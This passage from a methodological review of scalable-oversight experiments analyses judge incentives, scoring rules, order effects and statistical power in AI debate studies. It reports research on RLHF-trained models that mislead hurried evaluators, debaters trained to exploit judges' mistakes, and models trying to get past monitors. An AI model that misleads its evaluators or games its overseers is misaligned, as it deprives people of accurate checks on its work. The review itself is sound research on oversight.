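| Revised | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

The arguments didn't help under either scheme. This result is less precise than the first, because the degrees of freedom in the published analysis imply that only 13 judges contributed to it. If the effect of arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 8 points, the confidence interval would be at least ±5 points. Still, a benefit of 10 points, like the one later found for longer debates about hidden stories, would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

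The change in the bonus scheme affected the percentage of correct answers more than the arguments did. Suppose a judge is 65% sure of an answer. Under the original scheme, the best way of answering earned 19 cents on average and abstaining earned 15. Under the revised scheme, answering earned at most 17 cents on average and abstaining earned 20. The judge should therefore have answered under the original scheme and abstained under the revised one. With quotations alone, the percentage of correct answers fell by 8 points, although judges who answered were slightly more accurate than before. Experiments with different rules for abstaining therefore can't be compared on the percentage correct alone.

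Even here, the change in bonuses may not explain the whole effect. Several judges had said in a survey that they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to look indecisive or thought the task was to pick an answer. When the researchers changed the bonuses, they also told judges that knowing when to abstain was a key part of the task and that abstaining often wouldn't disqualify them.

### Three minutes to catch a misleading answer

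A time limit can also make a model look more deceptive than it would to a careful reader. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to earn high ratings makes its mistakes harder to spot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model against an automatic predictor of human ratings. Wen and colleagues used two such predictors for questions about QuALITY stories, but for programming problems they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests.

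People then evaluated answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per story question and could consult the story. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluator errors before training | Evaluator errors after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
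|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, predictor trained on this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general predictor | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 points more often. To check that a few gullible evaluators weren't responsible, Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on outputs from before and after training. On programs, nine of the ten students did worse after training, with p = 0.049 for the average change. If that average matches the overall rise of 14 points, its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 29 points, so ten people were enough to show that the problem exists but not how large it is.

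The evaluators would very probably have approved fewer wrong answers about the stories if they had had more time. They used the whole three minutes, and a full reading takes five to ten times as long. The answer key comes from groups of people who had no time limit, so most of the errors should disappear with enough time and enough readers. Wen and colleagues call their limit "decent yet not redundant" and didn't vary it. They point out that public ratings of chatbots often come from people who spend about a minute. Their result is relevant to that kind of rating, but it can't show how often evaluators would approve a misleading answer after checking it for an hour.

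Later evidence casts doubt on the training rather than the time limit. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the published code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward predictors received none of the story text. A model trained this way had little to learn except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied full stories and made a few other changes, including a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

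The replication repeated only one of the three training setups and didn't rerun the human evaluations. So the original human data still show that hurried people accept convincing wrong answers, but they are weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such answers.

### What judges earn by being right

Researchers have paid judges in very different ways, so the same instruction to "do your best" comes with different reasons to obey it.

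| Study | Basic pay | Reward for a good judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | At least $20 an hour | None |
| Michael and colleagues | Hourly, whatever the score | A place on a leaderboard |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | $0.15 per question | $0.40 per correct answer |
| Wen and colleagues, stories | $1.50 per question | Another $1.50 if correct |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | $1 to $9 per program | More for confident, correct verdicts |
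| Recchia and colleagues, Study 2, second wave | $17.50 per question plus $20 | $15 per correct answer |

Hourly pay gives people no reason to rush, but also no financial reason to be careful. Bowman and colleagues relied on professionalism and report that all their judges made a serious effort, each sending several pages of questions and comments. A bonus per correct answer rewards care, but it also rewards speed if judges can take on more questions. It also gives judges no reason to report their confidence honestly.

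Rewards for confidence are easy to get wrong. When evaluators judged programs, Wen and colleagues paid them $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, they paid $4 and $2, and evaluators who said they were unsure got $2. An evaluator who was guessing, with an even chance of being right, could expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% confidence and $2 from admitting to being unsure. Claiming certainty had the highest expected payment for anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of being right.

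Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a probability. Oddly, many of the student evaluators didn't give the answers that would have paid them most. The increase in wrongly approved programs came mainly from verdicts at 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew that hard programs often hide bugs. People evidently don't follow a payment scheme's incentives exactly, so even a scheme that is correct in theory doesn't guarantee honest probabilities.

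### How a penalty tells judges when to stop

In the 2023 human debates, the judge decided when a session ended. Without some cost, a judge could have kept asking until the debaters had quoted the whole story, which would have closed the gap the experiment was meant to study. Michael and colleagues discouraged this with the penalty of 0.05 per extra round in their scoring rule. A session with t extra rounds and a final probability p on the correct answer scored

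log₂(p) − 0.05t

The logarithmic part is a proper scoring rule, meaning that judges get the best average score by reporting what they really believe.

Suppose a judge is 80% sure of an answer. Stopping now gives an expected score of

0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) = −0.72

before subtracting for rounds already used. Suppose the judge thinks another round has a three-in-four chance of raising that confidence to 90% and a one-in-four chance of lowering it to 50%. The expected score after that round is about −0.60, or −0.65 with the penalty, so it is worth continuing. If the round would only move the judge to 85% or 75%, with equal chances, the expected score is −0.71 before the penalty and −0.76 after it. The judge should then stop.

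The penalty for one more round is mild, equal to the loss from lowering the probability of the correct answer from 90% to 87%. A judge who expects the next round to settle the matter completely should ask for it unless they are already more than 99.4% sure.

Some of the judges who ended debates too early may have been responding rationally to confidence they shouldn't have had. Judges who said they were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Suppose a judge reports 99.5% confidence. If the judge believes that figure, even a round that would settle the question seems worth less than its 0.05 penalty, so stopping seems sensible. But if the true chance of being right is 88%, the expected score is −0.92, and the same round would be worth about 18 times the penalty.

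The size of the penalty can also affect the comparison between protocols. Debates were on average only 68% as long as consultancies, which suggests that judges needed more material from a lone consultant. A larger penalty would probably have cut consultancies short more often and made debate look better, while removing the penalty might have narrowed the gap. The 10-point advantage of debate is therefore the advantage at this particular penalty per round.

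A leaderboard can also reward judges for overstating their confidence, even when doing so lowers their expected average score. Suppose judges complete ten sessions each and are right 90% of the time. A judge who always reports 99% has a 35% chance of getting all ten right and finishing ahead of every judge who reports 90%. But the expected average score is −0.68 for reporting 99%, compared with −0.47 for reporting 90%. Michael and colleagues asked participants to maximise their average, and longer records make overstating confidence less attractive, but participants who enjoy winning may not have aimed only at the average.

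### A bonus nobody earned

None of these experiments randomly assigned some judges to earn more for correct answers. Study 1 by Recchia and colleagues comes closest. It randomised the offer of a £6 bonus on top of about £18 in pay, and the offer had no significant effect.

The bonus was for useful questioning strategies, so this isn't evidence that paying for accuracy fails. After the trial, the researchers showed GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation and had it imitate that person's questioning strategy on 72 new questions. The participant would earn £6 if this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75% to at least 85%. Nobody earned the bonus, although one person's conversations brought the model to 84.9%.

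Participants could not know whether a strategy would pass that test, and choosing the right answer did not directly improve their chance of winning the money. The null result therefore applies to announcing a remote prize for a teachable technique. It is also not very precise, because with about 96 people in each group and scores that varied by about 20 points, the trial needed a true effect of roughly 8 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

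### Why the two waves of Study 2 are hard to compare

In Study 2, freelancers researched GPT-4's answers with or without AI-written guidelines. Recchia and colleagues paid them for accuracy only in the second of two waves. They had planned the two waves for logistical reasons, but after the first they decided that the instructions and incentives were deficient and revised them.

People in both waves earned $17.50 per question. In the first wave, they could earn another $100 by explaining their reasoning. In the second, they had to explain it, and they earned a bonus of $15 for each correct answer on 45 questions. The bonus could reach $675, on top of basic pay of $840.

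The time instructions also changed between the first and second waves. Everyone was supposed to aim for about 20 minutes of research. People in the first wave who reached a conclusion early had to spend the remaining time checking other claims in GPT-4's answer, while those in the second could stop. The second wave was also explicitly allowed to go over 20 minutes, though few people did.

The table gives the average improvement in the log-odds of the correct answer, with standard deviations in brackets.

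| | With guidelines | Without guidelines | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (67 people) | 0.92 (0.42) | 1.19 (0.49) | −0.27 | 0.018 |
| Wave 2 (39 people) | 1.15 (0.50) | 1.13 (0.56) | +0.02 | 0.87 |

The guidelines seem to have done harm in the first wave but not in the second. However, the second wave's 95% interval (about −0.32 to +0.36) includes the first wave's estimate.

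A direct test compares the two effects, which differ by 0.02 − (−0.27) = 0.29. The published figures don't give the size of each group. If the groups within each wave were equal, the standard error of this difference is

√(0.42²/33.5 + 0.49²/33.5 + 0.50²/19.5 + 0.56²/19.5) = 0.20

The difference is about 1.4 standard errors from zero, so p is about 0.15, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.11 to +0.69. Testing the final log-odds, without subtracting the starting level, also gives p of about 0.15. The trial would have needed about four times as many people to detect a change of 0.29 reliably.

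Even a significant change would have several possible causes. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the bonus and the freedom to take longer made everyone's research more thorough, which masked the harm from the guidelines. Results from the group without guidelines give little support to this idea. That group's accuracy was 74% in both waves (the interval for the change was about ±3 points), and its average improvement was slightly smaller in the second wave.

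The timer is another possible explanation. The waves also differed in whether the 20 minutes started before or after people read the question and the guidelines. If the clock was already running while people read in the first wave, those with guidelines had less time left for research. The harm would then have come from the lost time rather than from bad advice. The guidelines may also have been a greater burden when people had to keep checking claims after making up their minds.

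Pay, time limits and the rules about explanations all changed at the same time, and each wave had different participants. The researchers randomly assigned the guidelines, so comparisons within each wave are fair, but they didn't randomly assign people to the old or new conditions. Reanalyzing these data therefore can't establish whether the bonus or the extra time caused any difference between waves.

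A new trial could offer the bonus to a random half of its participants while keeping everyone's time instructions the same. People's accuracy in Study 2 varied by only about 5 points, so 106 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 3 points. At the second wave's rates, the bonuses would cost roughly $26,000.

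## Reusing questions, order effects and practice

Researchers who compare two protocols can give judges the same questions under both or different questions under each. Reusing questions cancels out differences in difficulty, but a judge who sees a question a second time may remember something about it. Using different questions avoids this problem, though one set may happen to be easier.

Suppose a typical judge's accuracy varies with question difficulty, with a standard deviation of 25 points between questions. The average over 100 randomly chosen questions then has a standard error of 25/√100 = 2.5 points, and the difference between two separate samples of 100 has a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. Differences in difficulty alone would make two equally good protocols differ by 7 points or more in about one experiment in twenty.

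Memory can bias the comparison as much. Suppose judges always get consultancy first and debate second on the same questions, and they get 25% of the questions wrong under consultancy. If they correct a fifth of those mistakes just because the story is now familiar, debate's accuracy rises by 5 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the second debater.

### How long radiologists remember a scan

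Radiologists often read the same scans under two conditions, so they have studied this problem. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) describes earlier experiments in which readers recognised images slightly better than chance after gaps of minutes to days. One experiment found that readers had no conscious memory of the images after 50 days.

When participants see the same questions twice, the usual precautions are a long gap between sessions and a balanced order of conditions. In *Temporal subtraction CT with nonrigid image registration improves detection of bone metastases*, researchers randomly divided 18 observers into two groups of nine. One group read the scans first without the subtraction images and then with them, and the other group did the reverse, with more than 30 days between sessions. All the observers practised on ten other patients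 first.

Haygood and colleagues reviewed 68 radiology experiments in which memory could have affected the results. In 30 of them, the conditions were ordered in a way that limits this bias, but in 15, every reader saw at least one condition in the same position. The median gap between conditions was only 14 days, and 36 reports left out at least one detail needed to judge the risk of bias.

In some oversight experiments, participants answer the same question before and after receiving help. Remembering the first attempt is harmless in this design, because the second answer is supposed to build on the first.

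### Each question once per judge

The counterbalanced design described earlier avoids repeating questions and still balances difficulty. In its simplest form, two groups of judges answer the same two sets of questions, with the protocols swapped. In this invented example, debate adds 10 points, the second set is 10 points harder, and group 1 is 6 points more accurate than group 2.

| | First set of questions | Second set of questions |
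|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Debate: 86% | Consultancy: 66% |
| Group 2 | Consultancy: 70% | Debate: 70% |

Debate appears to add 20 points in group 1 alone and nothing in group 2 alone. Averaging the two debate cells gives 78% and the two consultancy cells 68%, which recovers the true 10-point effect.

If everyone works through the first set before the second, this layout also balances practice effects. Group 1 starts with debate and group 2 with consultancy, so a general improvement over time raises scores under both protocols equally.

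Counterbalancing the order doesn't balance carry-over that runs in only one direction. Suppose people who judge debates learn to imagine what a missing opponent would say, and so score 4 points higher on later consultancies, while judging consultancies doesn't help with later debates. Group 1's consultancy score rises to 70%, and the estimated benefit of debate falls from 10 points to 8. Researchers can check for this by comparing the groups on the first set only, before anyone has changed protocol. That comparison uses half the data and no longer cancels differences in skill between the groups, so it is very imprecise with a small panel.

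### Help first, then none

In the 2022 sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues used separate random samples of 100 questions for the two conditions. Even an unlucky 7-point difference in difficulty between the samples wouldn't explain gains of 18 and 28 points. They could have removed the uncertainty about difficulty without collecting more answers by having some judges swap the two samples.

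The order of the conditions is harder to defend. Every judge finished all 100 questions with the assistant before starting the 100 without it, and saw the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues argue that any learning would therefore "yield a bias toward a null result." Practice would make judges better at the later, unaided questions and so shrink the measured benefit of the assistant.

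That is right as far as learning goes. The reading task may even have a second source of learning, because QuALITY has several questions per story. A judge could have read a story with the assistant and later read it again without the assistant.

But people also get tired or bored. At up to five minutes per question, the assisted half of the reading task could take more than eight hours, and the unaided half could take as long. With no bonus for correct answers, judges had little reason to keep trying once the work became harder and duller. Fatigue would lower the unaided score and exaggerate the benefit of assistance.

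Losing an assistant may itself also worsen performance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems and let a random group use GPT-5 on all but the last three. On those three, people who had just lost GPT-5 solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

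Much of that 17-point gap could come from the exclusions. The researchers removed anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and people with GPT-5 could avoid the second exclusion by copying its answers. The rules removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the GPT-5 group. If everyone removed would have solved 20% of the final problems, keeping them would shrink the gap to about 4 points.

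Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment by screening people before anyone had help. The group given GPT-5 scored 71% and the other group 77% (p = 0.019), with an interval for the difference of about 1 to 12 points. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. The lower scores were concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers. Because they chose to use it that way, other differences between people could explain the pattern.

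If losing the assistant lowered the 2022 judges' scores by 6 points, its real benefit would still have been substantial, at about 12 points on the exam questions and 22 on the stories. The loss may have been smaller, because the Surge judges questioned their assistant at length instead of just copying from it, but the direction of the bias is unknown. Starting half of the judges without the assistant would have helped to determine it.

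### Learning that the model alone didn't get

The argument about learning applies only to the comparison between assisted and unaided judges. When Bowman and colleagues compare assisted judges with the model alone, learning favours the judges. The judges saw the correct answer after every question, so they could work out which ways of questioning the assistant worked. They learned, for example, to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. The strongest version of the model saw five solved examples on the exam task and none on the reading task.

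Bowman and colleagues tested whether judges learned over time by comparing the first and second halves of each judge's assisted work. Five of the eight judges improved, and the average change was 0.7 points. But each half contains only 50 questions per judge, so even if the answers are independent, the interval around that average runs from about −5 to +7 points.

The check would also miss fast learning. A judge might start at 66% accuracy, climb steadily to 76% over the first ten questions and stay there. Their average for the first half would be only about 1 point below that for the second, close to what Bowman and colleagues found. But without seeing the answers, the same judge might have stayed at 66%, which matches the strongest version of the model on the exam questions. The judges' 10-point advantage over the model could then come entirely from seeing the answers.

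There is no evidence that this happened, and ten questions may be too few to learn that much. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that showing the answers removed one of the main difficulties of oversight, which is knowing when a method is reliable enough to use. They planned to let judges practise on a different task in later work. That would keep most of the benefits of training and more fairly test what judges can do when nobody knows the answers.

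### One question per story

Michael and colleagues took more care to limit memory effects in their 2023 human debates. Each participant could judge only one question about each story, because facts revealed in one session might give away the answer in another. Usually two or three people read and debated each story while the other participants judged. This saved the debaters time, since they could use one reading for several sessions.

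The rule keeps judges from carrying over memories of a story, but it doesn't make the sessions independent. Based on the averages in the paper's appendix, the human debates covered roughly 54 stories and 107 questions, with nearly three debates per story. A confusing plot could therefore mislead several judges.

Some questions also had more than one debate, originally so the team could measure how much the outcome varied on a single question. Appendix D uses these repeats to check for dependence. If the story largely determined whether judges were right, the variance of verdicts within stories would be well below the variance across all sessions.

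| Variance of correctness | All sessions | Within stories | Within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Human consultancy | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 debate | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 0.16 | 0.21 | n/a |

Michael and colleagues saw no clear sign of clustering because only one of the seven figures for stories and questions is lower than the overall variance, and only slightly.

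The table can rule out only very strong dependence. With enough data, the variance within comparable stories shouldn't exceed the overall variance. Here it usually does, which suggests that the estimates are noisy. Two verdicts on the same question have a sample variance of 0 if they agree and 0.5 if they don't. If the repeated human debates amount to 48 such pairs, the interval for the variance within questions runs from about 0.09 to 0.21, so as much as a third of the variance could lie between questions. A similar calculation with three debates per story shows that up to about a fifth could lie between stories.

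If the debates and consultancies covered different stories, the p-value for debate against consultancy would rise from 0.043 to above 0.05 even if only about 5% of the variance lay between stories. Where the two protocols shared stories, some of the dependence between results from the same story would cancel. A comparison within shared stories would be a better check than the variances, and the released data should allow it.

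Participants in this experiment also saw the correct answer after each session. Michael and colleagues gave this feedback to help judges and debaters adapt to each other as much as possible with limited data, but they note that it may not be available in real use. The judges who reached 84% accuracy with debate were therefore learning from the correct answers as the experiment went on.

### How practice changes the effect itself

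Practice can change how much an aid helps judges, as well as how accurate they are in general. Judges may come to rely on the aid too much, start ignoring it, or learn when to trust it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, July 2026) defines four effects that separate these changes. The invented accuracies below illustrate the four effects at a judge's hundredth question.

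| Help on the first 99 questions | Help on the hundredth | Accuracy on the hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 60% |
| Never | Yes | 74% |
| Always | Yes | 68% |
| Always | No | 55% |

The immediate effect is the effect of help on someone who has never had it before, here 74 − 60 = 14 points. The habituation effect is the effect of earlier help on someone who has help now, 68 − 74 = −6 points. Their sum, 8 points, is the global effect of always having help instead of never having it. The skilling effect is the effect of earlier help on someone who no longer has it, 55 − 60 = −5 points, so this judge has lost some skill.

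An organisation deciding whether to give its overseers a permanent assistant needs to know the global effect. If the judge's assisted accuracy was steady at 68%, an experiment that provided help first and then removed it would report a gain of 68 − 55 = 13 points instead of 8, because it measures the global effect minus the skilling effect. Bowman and colleagues' argument about bias amounts to assuming that the skilling effect isn't negative and that fatigue doesn't matter.

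| Design | What a simple comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Some judges always have help, others never | Global effect |
| Each question randomly has help or not | A mixture that depends on how much help judges have had |
| All judges have help first, then none | Global effect minus skilling effect, if nothing else changes |
| Judges start or stop having help at different times | All four, if some judges always have help and some never do |

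Wang and Baiocchi call the last design a stepped double wedge, because a chart of who has help at each point shows one staircase where help starts and another where it stops.

Randomising each question separately can give the wrong result when earlier help affects later answers. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and constant exposure eventually makes people 20 points more likely to agree with it. By Wang and Baiocchi's formula, a long experiment that offers help on a random half of the questions understates the global effect by 5 points, because its judges have had only half the exposure. If constant exposure instead makes people 20 points more likely to agree when the model is right and 20 points less likely when it is wrong, the experiment understates the effect by 10 points.

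The design therefore influences the behaviour it is meant to measure. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, had already modelled how an experiment's design can bias the people making decisions. Wang and Baiocchi add a design that can measure these changes in behaviour.

This problem could also affect the main test by Khan and colleagues, in which the same people judged both debates and consultancies. If debates taught them to doubt a lone adviser, they would score higher on consultancies than people who had judged only consultancies, and debate's advantage would look smaller than it is.

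Wang and Baiocchi's formal results cover fixed algorithms that give a single recommendation. They don't cover most language models, whose answers depend on what the user asks. The four effects are still plausible for a judge in a debate, but the bias sizes above are only illustrative.

### What existing trials measure, and what small ones can

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help, published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial gave some people help more than once, but only 51 (19%) examined whether the effect changed with exposure or lingered after the help ended. The median trial had 89 people making 28 decisions each.

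The count of 51 is approximate. Elicit, an AI research tool, searched for and screened the trials and extracted the data, which one researcher then checked. She changed the entry for repeated exposure in 36 cases, 22 from "no" to "yes" and 14 from "yes" to "no". She did not see the trials that Elicit wrongly screened out.

The double wedge needs more people than most oversight experiments have. Its simplest version needs at least two judges per time period, and each judge who starts or stops partway contributes less to the estimate of the global effect. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing over-reliance, it took about 175 people for the double wedge to become more accurate than randomising each question when the carry-over was strong (20 points), and about 830 when it was half as strong. With twenty judges, randomising each question will often give the more accurate estimate, even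 though it is biased.

A small experiment can still balance the order, let judges practise on separate questions, and publish each session's place in the order so that others can look for trends, though it won't reliably detect small ones. If 20 judges each complete 40 sessions, half with each protocol, the change in debate's advantage between the first and second halves has a standard error of at least 6.5 percentage points. The advantage would have to grow or shrink by about 18 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

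## Testing whether oversight holds up as models improve

To find out whether a protocol keeps helping as the capability gap between models and their weaker judges grows, researchers have to measure its benefit at two or more gap sizes and estimate how much that benefit changes. This change is an interaction between the protocol and the gap.

### Why a trend needs more data than a difference

The benefit of debate with one model is the difference between two accuracies. The change in that benefit from a weaker to a stronger model depends on four accuracies, each with its own error. If researchers divide the same number of sessions among four groups instead of two, each group is half as large, so the variance of each accuracy doubles, and there are twice as many variances to add. The estimated change therefore has four times the variance of a benefit estimated by using all the sessions on one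 model.

Detecting a 10-point change in the benefit thus takes four times as many sessions as detecting a 10-point benefit. The change may well be smaller than the benefit, and halving the change to be detected quadruples the number of sessions again. The table assumes accuracy of about 80%, independent sessions and 80% power.

| Effect to detect | Sessions needed in total |
|---|---|
| Debate adds 10 points with one model | 500 |
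| Debate's benefit changes by 10 points between two models | 2,000 |
| Debate's benefit changes by 5 points between two models | 8,000 |

The main human test by Khan and colleagues had 953 sessions.

Adding sessions doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing only a few models. Two equally capable models can differ in how readily they defend a wrong answer, as researchers saw in the code pilots at New York University. Suppose debate's benefit varies between models of the same strength with a standard deviation of 5 points. A comparison of one weak model with one strong model then has a standard error of at least 7 points, even with unlimited judges. Testing three models at each level would reduce that minimum to about 4 points and would also show how much similar models differ.

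The result can also depend on the scale used to measure the benefit. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 60% to 80% with a weaker model and from 80% to 92% with a stronger one. The benefit shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, but the odds ratio rises slightly, from 2.7 to 2.9. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data, since either trend could be reported as the main finding.

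### Human debaters and GPT-4

In the 2023 experiment with nineteen participants, debate beat consultancy by 10 points when people argued and trailed it by 2 points when GPT-4 argued. People were the stronger debaters at the time, so the results fit the hope that debate becomes more useful as debaters improve.

The reconstructed counts put the change at 12.6 points. Its standard error is

√(0.844 × 0.156/154 + 0.740 × 0.260/96 + 0.782 × 0.218/87 + 0.803 × 0.197/76) = 8.3 percentage points

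The difference between the human and GPT-4 results has a p-value of about 0.13 (or 0.15 from the rounded percentages) and a 95% interval from −4 to +29 points, even if all the sessions are independent. So although the human result was significant and the GPT-4 result wasn't, the difference between them could easily be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting a change this large would have required about 1,400 sessions instead of 413.

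A clear difference would still have been hard to interpret. GPT-4 differed from the human debaters in writing style and in how readily it deceived, and its sessions began months later, when the judges had more practice. A better test would compare several versions of one kind of debater over the same weeks.

Michael and colleagues expect debate's advantage to grow with stronger debaters, but they also describe how it could fail. On some questions, the best strategy for both debaters may produce arguments too complex for the judge to follow, and the debate would end in a stalemate. Debates about short stories are unlikely to reach that point.

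### Stronger debaters, same questions

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants misled them. They made debaters stronger by generating more drafts of each argument and keeping the most persuasive, and rated them by how often they won. Selecting drafts this way makes a debater more persuasive but not more knowledgeable, so it reproduces only part of the difference between one generation of models and the next.

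Kenton and colleagues extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Their model judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the main debater. Stronger debaters again led to more accurate judges, though the effect was smaller than in earlier work.

The experiment used about 5 million model calls, but each task had only 128 questions. At 75% accuracy, 128 questions give a standard error of 3.8 points, and asking the same judge the same questions again barely reduces it. All nine tasks together have 1,152 questions, which give a standard error of about 1.3 points. The average trend is therefore much better established than the trend on any one task.

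The judge's ability also mattered. On tasks without a hidden text, debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues took this to suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is intermediate. If so, a test with only two gap sizes could easily mislead. A benefit of 0 points at a small gap, 8 at a medium one and 0 at a large one could look like steady growth or steady decline, depending on which two gaps the researchers picked.

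Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between a monitor and a model that tries to get past it. They gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. Elo is the chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. They plotted these ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers.

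In Engels and colleagues' debate experiments, the judge was the monitor. On three of four question sets, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat. On the fourth, both ratings were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues consider the first pattern promising because a good judge might stay effective against much more persuasive debaters.

The result is less encouraging for human judges, because people don't improve with each new generation of models. The rising line describes what happens when a better model replaces the judge, so only the flat line applies to people. It predicts that their accuracy will stay about the same as debaters get stronger, whereas Khan and Kenton found a rise.

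The flat line is also less certain than you would expect from the number of games, because each model contributes only one point and models from the same company tend to resemble each other. Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of general ability, and random error on the horizontal axis makes slopes look flatter than they are. If a fifth of the variation in the ratings were noise, the fitted slopes would be about a fifth too shallow.

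Engels and colleagues also calculated how often oversight would succeed when the overseen model was 400 points ahead in general ability. They allowed for several steps, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. The success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games, and it fell further as the gap grew. But if the debate judge had two answers to choose from, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues that Engels and colleagues used as a template, guessing would succeed half the time. Debate's lead over the other games may therefore be weak evidence of how well it works.

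In all three studies, the questions stayed the same while the models improved. In practice, people will give stronger models harder work. Suppose judges are right on 80% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones with a weak debater, and on 88% and 68% with a strong one. On a fixed set of questions, the stronger debater adds 8 percentage points. But if an organisation gives the weak model the easy questions and the strong model the hard ones, its judges' accuracy falls from 80% to 68%. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that debate might behave differently on harder questions, or on questions that require much more specialist knowledge.

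Researchers could address this objection by choosing new questions for each generation of models, so that each model answers the same share correctly on its own, and then checking whether the judges' accuracy falls. They would need reliable answers to increasingly hard questions, and the shortage of such answers is what led researchers to study oversight in the first place.

Most of these experiments also used debaters that had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. Carro and colleagues cite newer work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which such training improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. A trend found with untrained debaters might therefore not hold for trained ones.

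### Weak judges in the 2026 experiments

Several projects in 2026 looked for the conditions under which debate stops helping. Gabriel Recchia, who led the randomised trials of simple assistance, co-wrote one of them, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

Another proposal, disagreement resolution, replaces the contest between two models with a joint search for the point on which they really disagree. Non-expert judges, which were also models, reached 62.1% accuracy with this protocol, compared with 49.2% with standard debate. A gap this large would be statistically significant with about 110 independent judgments per protocol, but it doesn't show how well either protocol works as models improve.

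*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer to testing a trend. It covers eight combinations of task and model pair, again without human judges. One model proposed a solution to a problem in code, logic or mathematics, and a critic decided whether to agree. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer explained its solution without a critic.

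The main measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. It is harder to interpret than accuracy, but the published figures are enough to calculate the judge's accuracy. On the code problems, the larger Qwen proposer was right 73.7% of the time. The judge accepted 79.0% of its solutions after a debate (macro-F1 0.833) and 86.4% after consultancy (macro-F1 0.692).

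| | Accuracy | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 74% | 100% | 0% |
| Open consultancy | 80% | 95% | 38% |
| Debate | 88% | 95% | 67% |

The 7.6-point difference between the last two rows matches the one Elasky and colleagues report. Debate therefore beat simple deference by about 14 points, by catching wrong solutions without rejecting correct ones more often. People in the randomised trials of simple assistance never did this.

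This judge's accuracy probably came mostly from the critic. It judged 87.5% of cases correctly when the critic was right but only 46.6% when the critic was wrong, and Elasky and colleagues suspect it was largely accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. Rebuttals after the opening statements added nothing. One commenter objected that the setup was really an assisted grader, since nobody had to argue for a wrong answer.

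Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge is capable enough, which can be tested directly by comparing two pairs of Qwen models. The stronger pair had a 122-billion-parameter debater and a 35-billion-parameter judge, and the weaker pair had a 35-billion-parameter debater and a 4-billion-parameter judge. The table gives debate's advantage over consultancy in percentage points of accuracy, with 95% intervals. The last two columns are calculated from the published intervals, assuming the two pairs' results are independent.

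| Task | Stronger pair | Weaker pair | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) | 0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) | 7.0 (3.4 to 10.6) | under 0.001 |
| Mathematics | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) | 1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) | 1.0 (−1.5 to 3.5) | 0.43 |

The interaction is clear for code but not for mathematics. In mathematics, the benefit was significant for one pair and not for the other, but the two benefits were almost the same size. Even for code, both the debater and the judge changed between pairs, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The test was possible only because each pair answered more than 700 questions on each task, which would be very expensive with human judges.

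### People and models judging the same subjects

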